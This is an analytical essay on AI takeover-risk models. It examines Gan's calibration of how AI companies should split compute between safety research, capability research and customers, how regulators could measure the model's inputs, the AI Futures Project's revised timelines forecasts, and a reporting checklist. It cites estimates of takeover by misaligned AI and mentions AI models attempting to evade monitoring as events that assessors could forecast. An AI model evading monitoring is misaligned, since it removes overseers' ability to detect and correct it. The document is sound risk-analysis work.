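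Gan's hazard functions have as little empirical basis as the damage functions Pindyck criticised, so Pindyck's objection applies fully to the predicted risks. Weyant's defence works better for the funding threshold, because the overall scale of the danger cancels out of that calculation and companies could measure several of the remaining inputs.

### Several papers, one set of judgments

Gan's paper on compute allocation and his companion papers on risk ceilings, racing companies and international agreements all use the same takeoff model. They share the 18-month takeoff and the 75 and 40 percent targets, so they also share the fitted safety productivity of 0.086 a month. If the pause would lower the risk only to 50 percent rather than 40, the fitted value would fall to 0.060 in all four papers. Their agreement that early safety research is very productive therefore comes from a single shared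 assumption.

The companion papers test the effect of model structure by adding competing companies or a rival country while keeping the calibration fixed. A change in the advice therefore comes from the new actors or from a new objective or constraint. The comparison can't show that the original judgments were right.

Other published estimates of the danger describe different conditions. According to Gan, Greenblatt (2025) also gives 75 percent, for a takeoff with almost no safety effort, while Samotsvety Forecasting (2022) gives 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Averaging them would mix a risk that assumes a full-speed takeoff with one that doesn't.

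### What companies and regulators can measure now

For most of the takeoff period, the absence of a catastrophe will be weak evidence about the hazard functions. In Gan's baseline, the first half of the capability range takes about 15 months and accounts for a quarter of the cumulative hazard. The chance of getting through it safely is 71 percent if the risk at full speed is 75 percent, and 93 percent if that risk is 25 percent. Someone who initially thought these two versions equally likely should still give the more dangerous one a 43 percent chance after 15 months without a catastrophe.

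Gan suggests tracking how much compute goes to research, how much customers use or leave idle, how fast capabilities improve, and how much each kind of safety work lowers assessors' estimates of risk. Regulators would also need better evidence on the demand for AI services.

**Compute shares.** Company accounts already put rough bounds on these shares, but Anthropic plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to its registration statement as quoted by Gan. An auditor would need records for each use. Even correctly labeled records wouldn't show how much safety work advances capability. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could estimate how much a company would gain from using the capability insights found in its safety research. The group also suggests starting the safety floor at about 5 percent, adjusting the rules, and later raising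 the floor to perhaps 25 percent. Each increase would produce data that the calibration lacks on what extra safety compute achieves.

**Idle capacity.** Anthropic has said that demand has exceeded its capacity, which suggests that little of its compute sits idle for lack of customers. But Gan's advice depends on whether customers could also use the compute freed from research. A company could test this on a small scale whenever a large training run ends, by recording how many of the chips switch to serving customers and how long the switch takes. The results wouldn't establish what would happen if half of a company's compute became available at once.

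The exponent that links research speed to compute has switch points at 0.31 and 0.85. Estimating it requires separating the effect of compute from everything else that speeds up research. A recent study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, illustrates this. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that a combined test score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

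METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute don't explain the acceleration, although its public report omits the evidence for this. It guessed that AI itself now causes about 80 percent of the acceleration. Such guesses can change a model's advice. Suppose that research compute quadrupled over a period in which research became 1.9 times as fast. If compute caused the whole increase, the exponent would be ln 1.9/ln 4, or 0.46. If AI assistance caused 80 percent of it, compute could account for at most a 1.18-fold increase, and the exponent would be at most 0.12. With an exponent of 0.46, the advice depends on the continuation, but with 0.12 the advice is to take compute from research under either continuation. The quadrupling is invented, so neither value is an estimate for Anthropic. A company could get better evidence by randomly assigning different amounts of compute to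 similar research projects.

Gan cites estimates of token demand by Demirer and colleagues, which cover only the short run. To estimate the long-run price elasticity, researchers could follow the same business customers for a year or two after a price cut. They would have to separate the effect of the price cut from that of better models, which often arrive at the same time. An elasticity near 1.33 would favour taking compute from research under either continuation, and one near 4 would favour taking it from customers.

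**Hazard reduced by safety work.** Gan measures safety knowledge by the proportional cut in hazard, so outside assessors could estimate it by judging a company's risk before and after it adopts a safety method. If their estimate of the risk fell from 1 to 0.8 percent a month, knowledge would rise by ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, which equals about 2.6 months of safety research at Gan's baseline rate. The result would still depend on the assessors' judgment, which they could test by also forecasting more frequent events, such as attempts by AI models to evade monitoring, and comparing the forecasts with what happens.

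How companies divide their compute can't show whether the advice is right. Gan predicts that the ratio of safety to customer compute "should" fall during takeoff, but "should" here refers to the best policy. A company's ratio might fall simply because it wanted to spend less on safety.

### The revision of a forecasting model

The AI Futures Project used its own forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, to simulate the effects of its compute floors. Since 2025, outsiders have criticised the group's models, and the group has revised them several times and compared its forecasts with events.

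The first version accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. This version relied on AI models' time horizon, which is how long the tasks they can complete take people. One option let the time horizon grow faster than exponentially.

A simple example shows how much that option can matter. Suppose AI needs 17 more doublings of its time horizon to automate coding. If each doubling takes six months, AI gets there in 102 months, or 8.5 years. If the first takes six months and each later doubling is 10 percent shorter than the one before, AI gets there in 50 months. If that pattern continues, the time horizon becomes infinite after 60 months.

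This growth curve was a main target of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long article from June 2025 by titotal, a computational physicist. In it, titotal notes that the model has only about 300 lines of code and that its developers were open to criticism. Eli Lifland, one of the developers, checked the article for errors before publication and released an updated model that answered some of the objections, though titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

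Public code made this criticism easier but didn't guarantee that readers would find the problems. One reader, who wrote *The practical value of flawed models*, had already experimented with the simulation code and set the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to almost zero, but still missed several other problems that titotal found.

In December 2025 the group released a new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its forecast date for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old model's, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

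Comparison with a simpler model showed that the new version still depended heavily on time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one parameter, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. Researchers can use the simpler model to check this date but not the length of takeoff, because it doesn't cover what happens after AI automates research.

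Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged in August that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They added two other methods, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

time to full automation = D · log₂[(U₁ − 1)/(U₀ − 1)]

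U₀ is the uplift today, U₁ is the uplift at full automation, and D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo estimated U₀ at 2, U₁ at 20 and D at 5 months, which puts full automation 21 months away, in about May 2028. With his lower bound of 1.04 for U₀, it is 44 months away, in spring 2030. In surveys, Anthropic employees put uplift at 4 in April 2026, but workers may overestimate how much AI helps them.

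The August revision also corrected two errors that had made AI progress look too fast. The old code left out the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms, and when fitting the model to current progress, it assumed that AI wasn't yet speeding up research. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave similar dates, but he had chosen the parameters for all three, so they weren't independent. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his.

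The group also compared *AI 2027*'s predictions with what happened. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, or 75 percent when averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. In August the group estimated 70 to 90 percent, but it had dropped some old predictions from the comparison, so faster progress doesn't explain the whole rise.

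The largest surprise came in November, with METR's estimate for Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined the 1.9-fold pace with METR's guess about AI's contribution and concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4 percent even in their most aggressive set of forecasts. But the surprise depends on an uncertain measurement. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall pace of only 1.3 times the historical rate, which would put AI's contribution at about 1.24.

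The forecasters then discarded the simulated futures that didn't match the new estimate. In the remaining ones, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human team without AI. The date moved later when they also required AI's contribution to have been 1.2 in May 2026. This filtering favours some parameter values but keeps the same equations, so if an equation is wrong, the remaining futures may match the estimate for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no strong conclusion. After considering simpler models too, they all expected the milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

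This record makes the group's forecasts easier to evaluate, but it doesn't test the 75 and 40 percent risk judgments. The revisions also matter more for some recommendations than others. Cook and Corlouer's spending rates depend heavily on when AGI arrives, but Gan's funding threshold doesn't depend on when takeoff starts if the company's compute shares and the other inputs stay the same.

### A reporting checklist

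A modeller can make a recommendation much easier to check by labelling where each number comes from. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan separates targets, assumptions, fitted values and results implied by the model. In his model, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, and he labels this figure as implied by the model rather than measured. The following checklist extends this labelling to the whole recommendation, using Gan's allocation model as the example.

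| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the model minimises or maximises, and any limit it leaves out | It minimises the probability of catastrophe but sets no maximum acceptable risk |
| Boundaries | The actors, costs and period included, and who can't react to the policy | One company; the rival is a fixed deadline; total compute doesn't respond to the rule |
| Continuation | What happens after the modelled period, with results for the extreme cases | Customers receive 95 or 45 percent of compute after takeoff |
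| Source of each input | Whether each number is measured, judged, assumed or fitted, and which other models share it | The 75 and 40 percent risks are judgments that four papers share |
| Switch points | The values at which the advice changes, next to the plausible range | The starting research share has switch points at 42 and 64 percent |
| Failed variants | Versions that gave misleading results, and why the modeller rejected them | The reference reset credited delay with a false gain |
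| Evidence that would change the advice | A specific measurement and result, named before the data arrive | An audited research share above 64 percent would favour cutting research even with full redeployment |
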